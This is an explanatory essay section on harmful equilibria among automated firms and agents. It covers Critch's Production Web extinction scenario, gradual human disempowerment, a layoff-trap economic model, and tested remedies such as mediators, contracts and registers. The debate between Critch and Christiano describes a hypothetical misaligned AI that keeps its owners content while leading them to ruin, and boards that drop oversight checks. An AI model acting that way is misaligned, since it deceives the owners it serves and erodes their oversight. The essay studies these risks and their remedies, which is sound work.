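Each pattern described so far stays within one market or one kind of service. The people it harms still earn wages, vote and spend money elsewhere, which gives them some power to change it. Some researchers fear that automation could gradually take away that power. Nobody has observed a harmful equilibrium that covers a whole economy, and the argument that one could form rests on hypothetical scenarios and a recent economic model of layoffs. The evidence is better on why smaller patterns are hard to leave and how some ended.

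### Companies that trade mostly with each other

The best-known scenario comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls it the Production Web. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Software companies sell a program that studies a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly.
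2. Firms that automate close deals faster. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground, so most of them automate too.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another, until together they need nothing from firms outside the group.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so regulators who look for harm to consumers find none. Even the firms' own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people.
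5. People come to depend on the firms' facilities for basic needs and can no longer shut them down. Production slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Both versions still end in human extinction. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same outcome whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front.

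This claim is stronger than saying that the firms are in an equilibrium. In the table game, an assistant that holds one table on principle changes the result from 2, 2 to 1, 4. By contrast, a firm in the Production Web that refuses to automate on principle shrinks, its rivals take over its customers, and the economy ends up the same. Repairing one AI system or closing one company would therefore achieve little. Critch points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one member out of it.

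### Would loyal systems let this happen?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the story depends on AI systems that don't really serve their owners. He argued that a loyal automated chief executive would warn the board of the danger and help it negotiate a way out with other firms. A system that keeps its owners content while leading them to ruin is misaligned, so he saw the main task as building systems that do what their owners want.

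Critch replied that the boards themselves would allow the drift. At first, the automated chief executive often checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the firm down, so the board asks for fewer. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board goes ahead anyway because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer a general slowdown, but they have no agreement, and antitrust law makes one difficult.

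Much depends on how expensive it is to keep control. Suppose a firm without such meetings grows by 10% a year. If the meetings reduce growth to 9.5%, the careful firm is 9% smaller than its rival after 20 years, which it can survive. If they halve growth to 5%, it is 61% smaller. Christiano expects the cost to be very low and gave an example about saving. Someone who saves 95% of their income while everybody else saves 99% would, by Christiano's rough estimate, lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller, a little under a third.)

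Neither side had measurements. Critch's reply makes the early steps of the story believable, since firms often drop checks that slow them down, but it does less to support the ending. It is hard to see why even moderately loyal systems would give no warning while their owners ran out of food, or why governments would not step in. Another participant noted that a handful of states hold most of the world's economic and military power and could force a slowdown if their own AI advisers warned them. Critch put the chance of extinction through such a race at 10% or more this century.

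### Why institutions look after people

The Production Web is mainly about firms. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry to governments and culture. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and a population that mostly consents to their rules. If AI can do the work, institutions lose one of their reasons to look after people, even if nobody decides to neglect them.

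A government's incentives can change with the source of its revenue. Suppose it collects $80 of every $100 from people's wages and $20 from AI companies' profits. If a policy raises those profits by 10% and lowers wages by 5%, the government loses $4 and gains $2, a net loss of $2. If $80 came from profits and $20 from wages, the same policy would bring in an extra $7. A minister who only wanted to balance the budget would reject the policy in the first case and adopt it in the second.

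Voters could still remove the minister, but Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to weaken people's defences in the others. People who earn less have less influence over companies and parties, AI systems produce more of what they read, and officials rely on AI to draft and apply the law. Those who refuse to hand decisions over to AI lose out to those who don't. This remains a scenario, though states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' work are a partial precedent. Many treat their citizens badly, but Norway shows that this isn't inevitable.

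In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. AI could invest on these people's behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would also decide which films, news and ideas to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers, would strongly want to stay in charge, and would be few enough to strike a deal with each other. Davidson guesses that aligned AI leaving every human powerless is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

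Kulveit answered that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings but can still work has wages to live on, while someone who lives on dividends might starve. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. One critic replied that English kings didn't lose their power peacefully, and that Charles I was executed in the process. Kulveit also argued that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it also shapes the demand for it.

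Davidson's conclusion may offer little comfort to people with no job and no shares, since it may make little difference to them whether machines or a few thousand owners hold power. Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing version of the argument. In it, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that don't seek power but don't quite serve their users either. People who use these systems freely get ahead of others, while humanity as a whole controls less and less. These users adopt beliefs that justify this, for instance that the distant future doesn't matter. Few of them want an AI that tells them what they are losing, so companies have little reason to make one.

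Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People have often fought back against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on AI in 2023. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ. The European Union has stronger job protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate, so a single worldwide outcome seems unlikely. These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, so resistance makes the future harder to predict but not necessarily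 safer.

### When every firm automates too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives an exact model of how competing firms could hurt themselves through automation, which the scenarios lack. In the model, workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts all the firms in the market.

The model has *N* identical firms, each of which chooses what share *a* of its jobs to automate. Three quantities matter:

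- *s* is the saving on each automated job, which equals the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI.
- *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. After a share *a*, adapting the next job costs *ka*.
- *ℓ* is the spending that all the firms together lose for each automated job. It equals *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*, where *η* is the share of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and *λ* is the share of their income that they spend with these firms.

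Compared with no automation anywhere, a firm's profit per job changes by

*sa* − *ℓā* − *ka*²/2,

where *ā* is the average rate of automation across all firms. A single firm accounts for only 1/*N* of this average. Automating one more job therefore brings it *s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *ka*, and it stops when this reaches zero, at

*a* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of spending and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The difference is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms. (The formulas apply when both results lie between 0 and 1.)

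Suppose seven firms have 200 jobs each, a worker costs $100 a day, and AI does the same job for $30. Adapting the first job costs almost nothing, and each further job costs 50 cents a day more than the one before. Workers who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay, so each is $70 a day poorer. They would have spent half of that with the seven firms, which therefore lose $35 a day between them, or $5 each. (These proportions come from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' illustrations.)

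A firm saves $70 and loses $5 in sales for each job it automates, so it continues until adapting the next job costs $65, which happens at 130 jobs, or 65%. The seven firms together lose $35 in sales for each automated job, which reduces their joint benefit to $35, so they would do best to stop at 70 jobs each, or 35%. The table shows how one firm's daily profit changes, in dollars, compared with no automation anywhere.

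| | Other six automate 70 jobs each | Other six automate 130 jobs each |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm automates 70** | 1,225 | −575 |
| **This firm automates 130** | 2,125 | 325 |

Whatever the others do, a firm earns $900 more a day by automating 130 jobs than by stopping at 70. All seven therefore automate 130, and each gains $325 instead of the $1,225 it would have gained if they had all stopped at 70. This is the booking assistants' dilemma with seven players. The 200 people who started at each firm also lose. Together they end up with $10,900 a day, compared with $15,100 if the firms had stopped at 70 jobs and $20,000 before any automation.

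Foreseeing the problem doesn't help, and neither does a partial agreement. If four of the seven firms made a pact, they would do best to automate 100 jobs each, and each would gain $550. The three outsiders would each gain $925 without giving anything up. A member that quietly broke the pact and automated 130 jobs would raise its gain to $775.

Pricing programs can sustain similar restraint because each detects a rival's price cut and can respond within hours. But a firm can't easily see how far its rivals have automated. The threat of retaliation is also weak, because firms can't quickly undo automation once they have paid for it.

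### How far the layoff model can be trusted

The size of the problem depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and recalculates the example.

| Change to the example | Jobs the firms automate | Best for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 65% | 35% |
| One firm instead of seven | 35% | 35% |
| A very large number of firms | 70% | 35% |
| Wages a fifth lower | 46% | 22% |
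| Owners spend half their profits with these firms | 61% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of their pay | 69% | 65% |
| Workers spend 2% of their income with these firms | 70% | 69% |

Spending by owners and lower wages narrow the gap but don't close it. The gap depends much more on what displaced workers earn afterwards. If they recover 90% of their pay, it almost disappears, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that economies have often created better jobs eventually, but that laid-off workers have suffered large and lasting losses in the meantime.

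The last row points to a weakness. Few people spend half their income with seven competing firms. If they spend only 2%, most of the lost spending would have gone to other industries, and the seven firms have almost nothing to gain from restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a larger problem, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in all the others. They may be right, but a model of the whole economy would also have to include owners' spending in every industry, new investment, and how governments and central banks respond to weak demand.

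The basic model also leaves out the benefit of lower prices. Its firms always sell the same quantity, so lost demand lowers prices. Customers who keep their income benefit, but the model's totals include only money. The result that better AI makes the problem worse needs the same caution. If AI also produces more per job, each firm automates further to take customers from the others. These gains cancel out when every firm does this, and the gap between 65% and 35% widens. But people also get more goods for their money, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't claim that better AI makes society poorer overall.

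The evidence so far shows layoffs but not yet the trap. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say job losses are not yet large enough to cause this. In their model, a tax equal to the loss that each automated job imposes on other firms ($30 in the example) would reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms.

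### What makes a bad pattern hard to leave

Davidson argues that a slow loss of power is less urgent than a sudden one, because people can study it as it happens and respond. This argument is strong if undoing a change later is about as hard as avoiding it now. Often undoing it is harder, and some patterns last for decades after people have noticed their faults.

One reason a harmful equilibrium could become permanent is that companies have already paid for the software that sustains it. Suppose an insurer can pay $3 million for software that replaces its claims department and saves $1 million a year for five years, leaving it $2 million ahead. A yearly charge of more than $400,000 on such software would make the purchase a loss. But once the insurer has spent the $3 million, even a $500,000 charge would not give it a financial reason to stop using the software, which would still save it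 $500,000 a year.

Lost skills make it even harder to return to human staff. Suppose hiring and training a new claims department would cost $1.5 million. At the start of the five years, the insurer would return to human staff only if the charge were above $1.3 million a year, more than three times the amount that would have prevented the switch. These figures are invented, but any cost of rebuilding the department raises the charge needed to bring human staff back. That cost also rises as former employees retire and nobody trains their successors.

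Participants stay with a shared standard even when each could switch because, as in the format game, nobody wants to switch without the others. Railways faced this problem on a large scale, because a train can't run on tracks of the wrong width. Jedlička describes how British companies fought a "gauge war" until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. Jedlička predicts that early decisions about how developers train and govern AI models will similarly influence later models.

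People also have little reason to fight a harm that is spread thinly. Suppose a pricing pattern costs ten million households $20 a year each and earns five companies $40 million each. For a household, an evening spent writing to its representative may be worth more than $20. Each company can spend millions on lobbying and still be far better off. Firms in the layoff model have the same problem, because each automated job costs each rival only $5 a day, too little to negotiate over.

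### What can undo it

New competitors haven't paid for the old system and don't depend on it. They help most against patterns that keep margins high by overcharging customers, because they can profit by charging less. An unpredictable newcomer also weakened collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. New competitors help much less where firms compete to cut costs. They make the layoff problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost spending, and in the Production Web a newcomer would have to automate to survive.

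Customers and business partners can also resist, like the hospitals that protested against downcoding and the job applicants who walked away from AI interviews. A reviewer of Critch's post criticised its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against those that automate too much. Both would slow the race and give people time to organise. But customers can leave only if they notice the harm and have an alternative. The Haiku users in Project Deal didn't notice their losses, and Esther couldn't choose another civil registry.

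Governments can change the rules for everyone at once, so no participant has to move first. They have acted quickly when the harm was sudden and visible, as in the flash crash. A slow decline in people's influence would involve no sudden event to prompt action, and the companies that benefited would have time to build political support.

National rules have limited reach. In one version of Critch's scenario, countries that regulate automated firms strictly lose business to other countries and then relax their rules. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad. But differences between countries make it harder for one bad pattern to take hold everywhere. A country that automates more slowly lets others see what they have lost, and its workers keep skills that the others would need if they wanted to go back.

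## How can a harmful equilibrium be recognised and broken?

A company in a harmful equilibrium usually sees its program working as intended. To recognise the equilibrium, somebody has to compare the company's records with those of its competitors, whoever runs the resource they share, and people who may not know the program exists.

### Two driving schools and one test centre

Suppose a test centre offers 60 driving tests a week. Two driving schools, A and B, each have 20 pupils who are ready for the test, and another 20 people have learnt privately. If each person books only one slot, there are enough for everyone.

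Each school's booking program then starts holding ten spare slots a week so that pupils can change their date at the last minute. Pupils pay each school a total of £300 a week for this, and ten slots per school go unused. For every ten slots that one school wastes, five of the other school's pupils and five private learners have to take the test in another town. Each trip costs £80 in fuel and lost time, which the schools pay for their pupils and private learners pay themselves. The table shows the weekly change compared with no spares.

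| | School A | School B | Private learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only A holds spares** | +£300 | −£400 | −£400 |
| **Both hold spares** | −£100 | −£100 | −£800 |

Four conditions together identify a harmful equilibrium, and this case meets all of them:

1. Each system meets its own target. The evidence is the target that each owner set and the program's results, which only the owner and its software supplier have. Both schools' records show that every pupil who asked for a new date got one.
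2. A party that changes alone loses. Each school can check this by switching off its spares for a few weeks while the other carries on. Either would lose £300 a week. The trial has to last long enough for the other school to react, and only the school that runs it knows the result.
3. A better pattern is attainable. The centre's attendance records show that 20 of the 60 slots now go unused, although learners used to fill them all. If 80 people wanted the 60 slots, 20 would have to travel whatever the programs did, and the problem would be a shortage.
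4. Someone identifiable bears the difference. The change costs £1,000 a week in total, and private learners bear £800 of it. Each of them knows only about one tedious journey, so somebody has to match the centre's records with those of the centre in the other town.

Nobody here holds all the data. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this as a general problem when agents from different organisations meet. Each organisation keeps its own logs and monitoring, which are not combined by default. The test centre is the best place to start, because it can at least count the empty slots. A regulator could then ask the schools for the rest of the data.

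A company that says "We can't stop unless our competitors do" should provide the results of a trial, not just an explanation. The claim is true in a harmful equilibrium, but it is also a convenient excuse for a company that has never tried stopping.

### Charges, deposits and liability

The test centre could take an £80 deposit for each slot and return it when a learner turns up. Ten unused spares would then cost a school £800 and bring in £300, so it would stop holding them whatever the other school did. Any deposit above £30 would be enough for this, but £80 matches what an unused slot costs other people, so a school could still keep a spare for the rare pupil who values it at more than that.

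A charge per message deters a sender only if it exceeds what one more message is worth to them. A penny per message stops someone whose advertisements bring in half a penny each, but not a job seeker who values each application at several pounds. The idea is older than spam filters. In *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, Levine (2026) is sceptical of such schemes, replying to a mailing-list participant who recalls trying to put "stamps" into the email standards of the 1970s. The post *talking to agents*, on a personal website, describes a recent small-scale version in which AI agents must pay to use a message box.

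Charges can shut out the poor. A driving school can leave £80 with the centre for a month, but a private learner on a low wage may not be able to, even if the money comes back. The usual answer is to charge only for use beyond a free allowance. IJCAI-ECAI 2026's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) applied this to an AI conference with too many submissions for its reviewers. The conference charges $100 per paper, but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors appears on any other submission, and uses the proceeds to support the reviewers. The allowance is imperfect, since a student's only paper incurs the fee if a co-author has submitted another.

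A free allowance also requires some way to tell people apart. The test centre can give one free booking per driving licence number. A restaurant that receives requests from AI assistants has no such number to check, and a program that poses as 20 diners would get 20 allowances.

Liability changes the payoffs by making those who harm outsiders compensate them afterwards. If each school had to compensate the private learners it displaced, ten spares would cost it 5 × £80 = £400, again more than the £300 they bring in. But if only one displaced learner in four claimed, the expected cost would fall to £100 and the spares would still be profitable. Learners also can't tell which school took their slot. The centre could avoid both problems by compensating displaced learners automatically and billing the schools in proportion to the spares they had held.

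The driving schools could also sign a contract with each other. In an example from *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), a contract that rewards cooperation leaves one player with less than 6, compared with 7 if both had cooperated without a contract, because that player has to hand over part of the gain. A forfeit for breaking the agreement avoids this, since nobody pays as long as both keep their word. A forfeit of more than £300 a week would be enough for the schools.

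### Caps, shared formats and a single channel

A simpler rule would be one booking per named learner. It would end the spares immediately, including the few that were worth having.

A restriction can raise the total payoff and still leave somebody worse off. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes two companies whose AI agents bargain over a contract. Each company chooses a cheap or an expensive model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. In the only equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second uses the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first company earns 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company loses 0.05 and so has a reason to oppose the ban. The first gains 0.72, so it could pay the second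 more than 0.05 to accept the ban and still come out ahead.

Caps can also stay in place after they stop being useful. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate contracts for fishing a shared pond, and software then enforced the contracts. The agents often set catch limits well below what the pond could sustain. In rounds where a contract was provably wasteful, they renegotiated it only 12% of the time. A cap on driving-test bookings should therefore have a review date.

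With a shared data format, the schools' programs could return a spare to the centre as soon as the schools knew they wouldn't need it, and the centre could offer it to the next learner. But the parties also have to agree on what the data mean. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. Both agents follow the format correctly, but the buyer's agent places the order for 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July.

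A stronger measure would be a single queue that every learner joins, whether through a school or alone, with the centre assigning the dates. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest similar priority queues, or caps on how much each user gets, for platforms where well-resourced users' agents take most of the appointments.

Shared standards can make collusion easier. If the schools published lesson prices in the same format as their free slots, each program could detect the other's price cuts within minutes, and quick detection makes high prices last. The format should therefore leave out prices. The centre needs to know which slots are free, but neither school's program needs the other's prices.

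### Letting a mediator choose

A mediator is a trusted party or program that agents can let choose for them so that they act jointly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mediators that nobody has to use and whose full plan everyone knows in advance.

Suppose the driving schools can delegate their bookings to a mediator. If both schools delegate, the mediator holds no spares. If only one delegates, the mediator holds ten spares for that school. When B has delegated, A can delegate too, and neither loses anything. If A holds spares itself instead, the mediator also holds spares for B, and A loses £100 a week. When B has not delegated, the mediator makes the booking that is best for A anyway. A therefore never does worse by delegating, and the same is true of B. The plan works without fines or goodwill because the mediator gives up one school's spares only if the other school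 has delegated too.

Madmon and Tennenholtz use the word more broadly, for anyone who improves the outcome by changing the rules, the payments or the information. In one of their games, two companies have to choose how their agents will communicate. The first has a strong model and prefers ordinary language. The second has a weaker one and prefers a structured format. The first company's payoff comes first:

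| | Second uses language | Second uses structure |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **First uses structure** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

The companies have two good equilibria but no obvious way to choose between them. In a third equilibrium, each picks its favourite seven times out of 12, so their choices clash slightly more than half the time and their combined payoff averages 1.83 instead of 8.

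A mediator could toss a coin and recommend the same choice to both companies. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each averages 4. The mediator could instead promise the first company a bonus of 6 if it uses language and the second doesn't. The first company then earns more from language whatever the second does: 5 rather than −2 if the second uses language, and 4 rather than 3 if it uses structure. Since the first company will always use language, the second does best to use it too, and the mediator never has to pay the bonus.

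The mediator in this free solution also has a lot of power, because the promise it chooses decides which company gets 5 and which gets 3. A mediator for the driving schools would know both companies' bookings and could favour one of them. It could also help both to squeeze out the private learners, who are not its clients. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that mediators should explain their interventions, and that designers can require that no participant ends up worse off and can count affected outsiders as participants. Publishing the plan and letting participants leave also help, although leaving does a participant little good if everyone else stays.

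They also answer the more basic objection that markets correct themselves and intervention may do more harm than good. They reply that mediation isn't always necessary, and that researchers should work out which conditions justify it. The four conditions above are a reasonable start, since they exclude cases where one company could fix the problem alone.

### Registers, licences and monitoring

Most of these remedies require someone to know which systems are involved. Chiodo and Müller propose a public register of important algorithms that lists who controls each one, where it operates and how it behaves. They also propose licensing developers and the companies that deploy such systems, as states license drivers. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe deployment and could lose the licence if their work caused harm.

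Chiodo and Müller argue that regulators could achieve a lot by covering only some systems, because the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems. Twenty systems form 190 pairs. If regulators cover ten of the systems, only 45 pairs contain no covered system, so they have dealt with about three-quarters of the interactions.

That calculation assumes that controlling one side is enough. This is true of a runaway loop like the one between the two booksellers, which ends when either program stops. In a harmful equilibrium like the one between driving schools, controlling one school would only put it at a disadvantage, so both sides must be covered. If ten of the 20 systems are on the register, both sides are listed in only 45 of the 190 pairs, less than a quarter, because the share of pairs covered is roughly the square of the share of systems listed. The share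 of actual interactions covered may be higher, because Chiodo and Müller would start with the largest and riskiest systems, which probably account for a large share of all interactions.

Companies would object that a register exposes their trade secrets. Chiodo and Müller accept this objection to a register of everything, which they consider infeasible anyway. But a register can be useful even if it shows only that a system exists and roughly how it behaves, while its inner workings stay secret. Other road users, for example, would benefit just from knowing which cars drive themselves. Small companies could consult the register without having to list their own systems.

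Their third proposal is automatic monitoring that shuts a system down when its behaviour suddenly changes. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital, whose faulty program traded about $29 million a minute. A limit like this would not stop the driving schools' programs, which operate on a small scale and behave the same way every week. The centre would do better to monitor the share of slots that go unused.

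### What happened when researchers tested remedies

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. To test whether language models would reach such outcomes, they had six models play social dilemmas with and without each remedy. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports the scores on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates.

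*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a longer list of mechanisms in a simulated market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods for 1 point per unit and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two. Agents therefore had to trade, but a partner could take the goods without delivering its own. The market ran for 200 rounds, and programs that always cheated joined in three waves until they made up 47% of the traders. The last column shows the average honest agent's total points.

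| Remedy | CoopEval score | Points in the market |
|---|---|---|
| None (in the market, agents could still talk) | 0.07 | 1,209 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1,556 |
| Dropping partners who cheat | – | 1,352 |
| Central supervisor with fines and suspensions | – | 1,288 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 0.23–0.32 | 1,105 |
| Complaints with compensation | – | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | – | 685 |

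Repetition scored 0.59 in CoopEval. The market has no separate figure for it, because its agents met repeatedly in every version.

Contracts did best in one study and worse than having no contracts in the other, probably because of the effort they required. In the second study, a market, agents had to propose, review and sign each contract. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without contracts, and broke 21% of the contracts that fell due. Mediation took a single step, cost nothing, and prevented cheating when both sides delegated a trade.

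The complaints system is the closest thing to a test of liability. A cheated agent gave up 1 point to file a complaint and received 3 if it won, but lost another 2 if the complaint was invalid. Agents rarely used the system. This supports compensating the displaced learners automatically, though it doesn't show that liability fails when claiming is easy.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so small differences in the market scores mean little. When they replaced the simple cheats with language-model saboteurs, honest agents' points rose by 14% in the first attempt. Ng and Shen suggest that the saboteurs gave the other agents more chances to trade, but the increase could also be chance. Mediation's 29% lead over no remedy looks more reliable, and the most effective of six attacks reduced mediation's result by only 13%.

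In CoopEval, when more successful strategies spread through the population, cooperation became almost complete under either mediation or contracts, while the score without any remedy fell to 0.02. Good rules can therefore make competition reward cooperation. But Tewolde warns that agents may also cooperate at other people's expense, and proposes "mechanism cards" that would document what each remedy requires, how well it works and what harm it has caused in tests.

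### What no contract can cover

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on all such remedies. Under certain conditions, self-interested agents with incomplete contracts will on average fall short of the best total outcome, however well designed the rules are. A contract is incomplete if it cannot distinguish between situations that call for different behaviour.

Suppose two firms' agents write a program together. A contract can require each to deliver its half, but nobody can verify how carefully an agent worked or trace later errors to one firm. Careful work by one agent costs its firm 3 and is worth 2 to each firm. A self-interested agent works carelessly because the cost of 3 exceeds its own firm's benefit of 2. If both agents worked carefully, each firm would gain 4 − 3 = 1, but no clause can secure this gain because careful work can't be verified. An agent would work carefully without any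 clause if it gave the other firm's benefit more than half the weight of its own firm's. Huang and colleagues call such agents prosocial.

This limit doesn't contradict the proof in *CoopEval*, where the remedies can respond to every action that matters. It is also less sweeping than it sounds. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues assume that in some situations no available rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium, and the loss follows almost directly from that assumption. They exempt cases where a contract can cover everything relevant or where payments for the right outcome are unlimited. The May 2026 version of the paper refers to a loss that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate, while the conference abstract says "common" instead of "realistic". The limit may well not apply to the driving-test case, because the centre can count unused slots and charge for them.

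Experiments suggest how far a harmful equilibrium can fall short of the best joint outcome. Five language models played a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' effort was hidden, and the best joint outcome was scored as 100%.

| What the agents were told to maximise | No contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|
| Their own payoff | 0% | 39% |
| Nothing in particular | 9% | 87% |
| The group's total payoff | 99.5% | 99.9% |

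The prosocial agents' success is unsurprising because they were following instructions. The middle row is more useful because those agents had no instruction about whose payoff to maximise. For them, an enforceable contract produced most of the improvement, even though it could not cover effort.

A company that wants an advantage will not tell its agent to maximise everyone's payoff, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can make a cooperative group collapse. The influence may also run the other way, since *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cooperative agent can spread cooperation to unmodified agents just by talking to them.

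### Testing agents in groups before release

The driving schools' practice of booking spares would pass a test run on past bookings, which is the problem Trivedi and colleagues describe. A simulated test centre where both schools run the same program would show that each loses £100 a week and that private learners are harmed too.

Tiberio Caetano of the Gradient Institute, which produced the Australian framework, said in an announcement by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." Lee and colleagues likewise argue that nobody can reliably infer a group's behaviour from tests of its individual members. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, however, proposes looking for properties of single agents that cause good or bad group outcomes. Developers could then test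 for those properties one agent at a time. This would take much less work, but somebody first has to run enough group tests to find out which properties matter.

In 2026 university researchers and AI companies such as Anthropic tested groups of AI agents, mostly in simulations they had built themselves. AI safety institutes from several countries have also worked together to test agents, but those tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

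Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations whose agents share a marketplace or platform make joint tests part of their agreement. The platform would provide a test environment that resembles the real one, and the tests would continue after release.

Realistic tests also need examples of what goes wrong in practice, and these are scarce. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record failures that have already made the news. Companies find subtler failures in their own systems all the time, but they worry that disclosing them would hurt their reputations. Reid and colleagues note that nobody collects these cases.
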